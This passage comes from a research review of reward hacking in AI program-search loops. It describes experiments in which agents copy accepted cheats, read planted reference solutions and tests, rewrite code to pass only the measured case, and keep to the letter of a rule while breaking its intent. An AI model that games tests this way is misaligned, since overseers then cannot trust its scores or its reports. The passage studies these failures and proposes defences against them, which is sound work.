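Without screening, GPT-5.2-Codex's top scores were the impossible ones mentioned earlier, so Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result.

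The paper concludes that screening improved the stronger model's results, but the scores don't support this. After a one-line rule removed scores above 3 from the output, the stronger model's best result was the same with and without screening. In the other three comparisons, the searches without screening did better. The rule therefore worked at least as well as the screening agent, which read every program.

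That rule works because the exploits scored far above anything a valid packing can reach. Most problems have no such gap between good results and impossible ones. Even in circle packing, a solution with slightly overlapping circles could score 2.64 and pass the rule. An exact overlap check would reject it with very little computation, though, so circle packing does not need a judging model.

Screening reduced the number of programs the stronger model could try by about a quarter. It had nothing to catch in the weaker model's searches, whose best scores were lower with screening. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the smaller number of programs tried, but screening reduced that number by only 8% in one comparison and 3% in the other. With two runs per condition on one task, the difference could easily be due to chance.

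They also conclude, from only two models, that more capable models hack more. The evidence that the weaker model did not hack is fairly strong, since the screen flagged none of about 376 programs and no unscreened run scored above 3. However, GPT-5.2-Codex also never scored above 3 in OpenEvolve, where it returned code in a single reply and could not explore files. Unless the two systems' evaluators differed, an agent's access to the evaluator may matter as much as its ability.

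The stronger model's hacking rate was twice as high when agents could read about earlier attempts. Vesper stores only programs that pass the screening, so the agents were not copying flagged hacks, but they may have copied hacks that the screening missed.

### Cheats that spread after rejection

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions told them not to write special code for particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments they could also read a record of their teammates' programs. The record normally labelled a program as accepted if the program had passed the visible tests.

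When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models reacted differently. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record (34%) still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated after the warning when the record listed the cheat as accepted.

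Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why acceptance raised copying so much. The record also supplies the only visible method that passed, since every honest program had failed. That would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

An evolutionary search shows the model an accepted exploit with a high score and an instruction to build on it. Many models would probably copy the exploit readily, and would keep copying it after it was rejected if its code stayed in the prompts. This is an inference, since Vaid did not test this kind of search, and models may copy exploits far less when the task can be passed without one.

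If the inference is right, a search loop should run its hidden tests before it marks a program as accepted. It should also delete rejected exploits from prompts, databases, error notes and the pool of parents. Vaid points out that whether deletion works is an open question, and without a warning the model might rediscover the exploit. Starting fresh sessions may also help. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

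### Stopping early

A shorter search has fewer chances to find an exploit. In the earlier example with a rare scoring bug, the search did best when it stopped at about 130 candidates, but a search of 1,000 with the bug repaired would have found a better winner. Stopping early misses discoveries that need a long search, and it does not protect against an exploit that turns up in the first round.

A team also rarely knows the best time to stop a search. In three searches that Gallego traced round by round, the measured and held-out scores moved together until the winning kernel began to depend on the measured settings. After that, the measured score kept rising while the held-out score fell. The best stopping point was obvious afterwards, but nobody could have identified it from the measured score during the search.

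Using the held-out score only to decide when to stop the search leaks little information about the held-out set. Suppose a team checks the score up to 20 times and stops at the first decline. Until then, the search learns only that it should continue, so the held-out set can influence only which of 20 candidates the search returns. With 5,000 held-out cases, the margin of error rises from 1.9 points for a single check to 2.6 for 20. If the held-out set is small, though, a chance decline may end the search too soon.

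### Penalising distance from a trusted start

The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning is meant to keep a model close to a starting version that the team trusts. If the penalty is λ times the divergence from the starting distribution Q, and a candidate x earns reward r(x), the best possible distribution is

P(x) ∝ Q(x) · exp(r(x)/λ).

Suppose the starting model produces a real breakthrough once in a million attempts and an exploit once in 10,000. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

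| Penalty strength λ | Share of exploits | Share of breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.015% |

Doubling the penalty nearly eliminates the exploit, but it also makes the breakthrough almost 50 times rarer. At either setting the exploit is 100 times as common as the breakthrough, because the penalty depends only on how unusual a candidate is, not whether it is sound. The penalty suits a team that wants modest, reliable improvements, but it hinders a search for something the starting model almost never produces. Avestimehr and colleagues' anchoring has the same limitation. Kwa and colleagues proved that rare, enormous rewards can defeat the penalty altogether.

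A search that edits programs could instead limit how much a candidate may differ from a trusted one. But an exploit can be a very small edit, like the missing cutoff in CacheCraft's policy.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions take almost no compute, so they are worth including even if they work only some of the time. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured the effect of instructions on 89 command-line tasks. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests in each agent's workspace, and software recorded every time an agent opened those files. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent opened them, under four of the five conditions they tested.

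| Model | No instruction | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Avoid exploiting a leak" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 16.3% |

Without an instruction, nothing clearly forbade opening the folder, and Claude Opus 5 sometimes disclosed in its final report that it had done so. The rates without an instruction include some behaviour that is hardly cheating. The general instruction roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

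Specific instructions worked much better, but a team can write them only for exploits it already knows about, which it could remove instead. Roth and colleagues consider the general instruction the most realistic case. Halving the cheating rate does little for a search that keeps the best of many attempts. If each of 20 attempts has a 34.5% chance of cheating, at least one will almost certainly cheat. At 15.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one cheating is still 97%.

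The planted files may be more useful for detecting cheating. A legitimate solution never requires opening them, so a search could discard any run that does. Under the general instruction, half of the first offences came in the first quarter of the run, so stopping those runs at that point would leave most of their budget unused. This check would catch only cheating that involves the planted files. On two other benchmarks, four of the same models cheated in at least 78% of runs on one and at most 2% on the other.

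Agents can also follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that it was still allowed to run the scripts inside. In one of Gallego's tasks, the rules forbade hard-coding a setting's value into the kernel. The winning kernel read the value at run time, as required, then switched to special code for the one value that the search measured.
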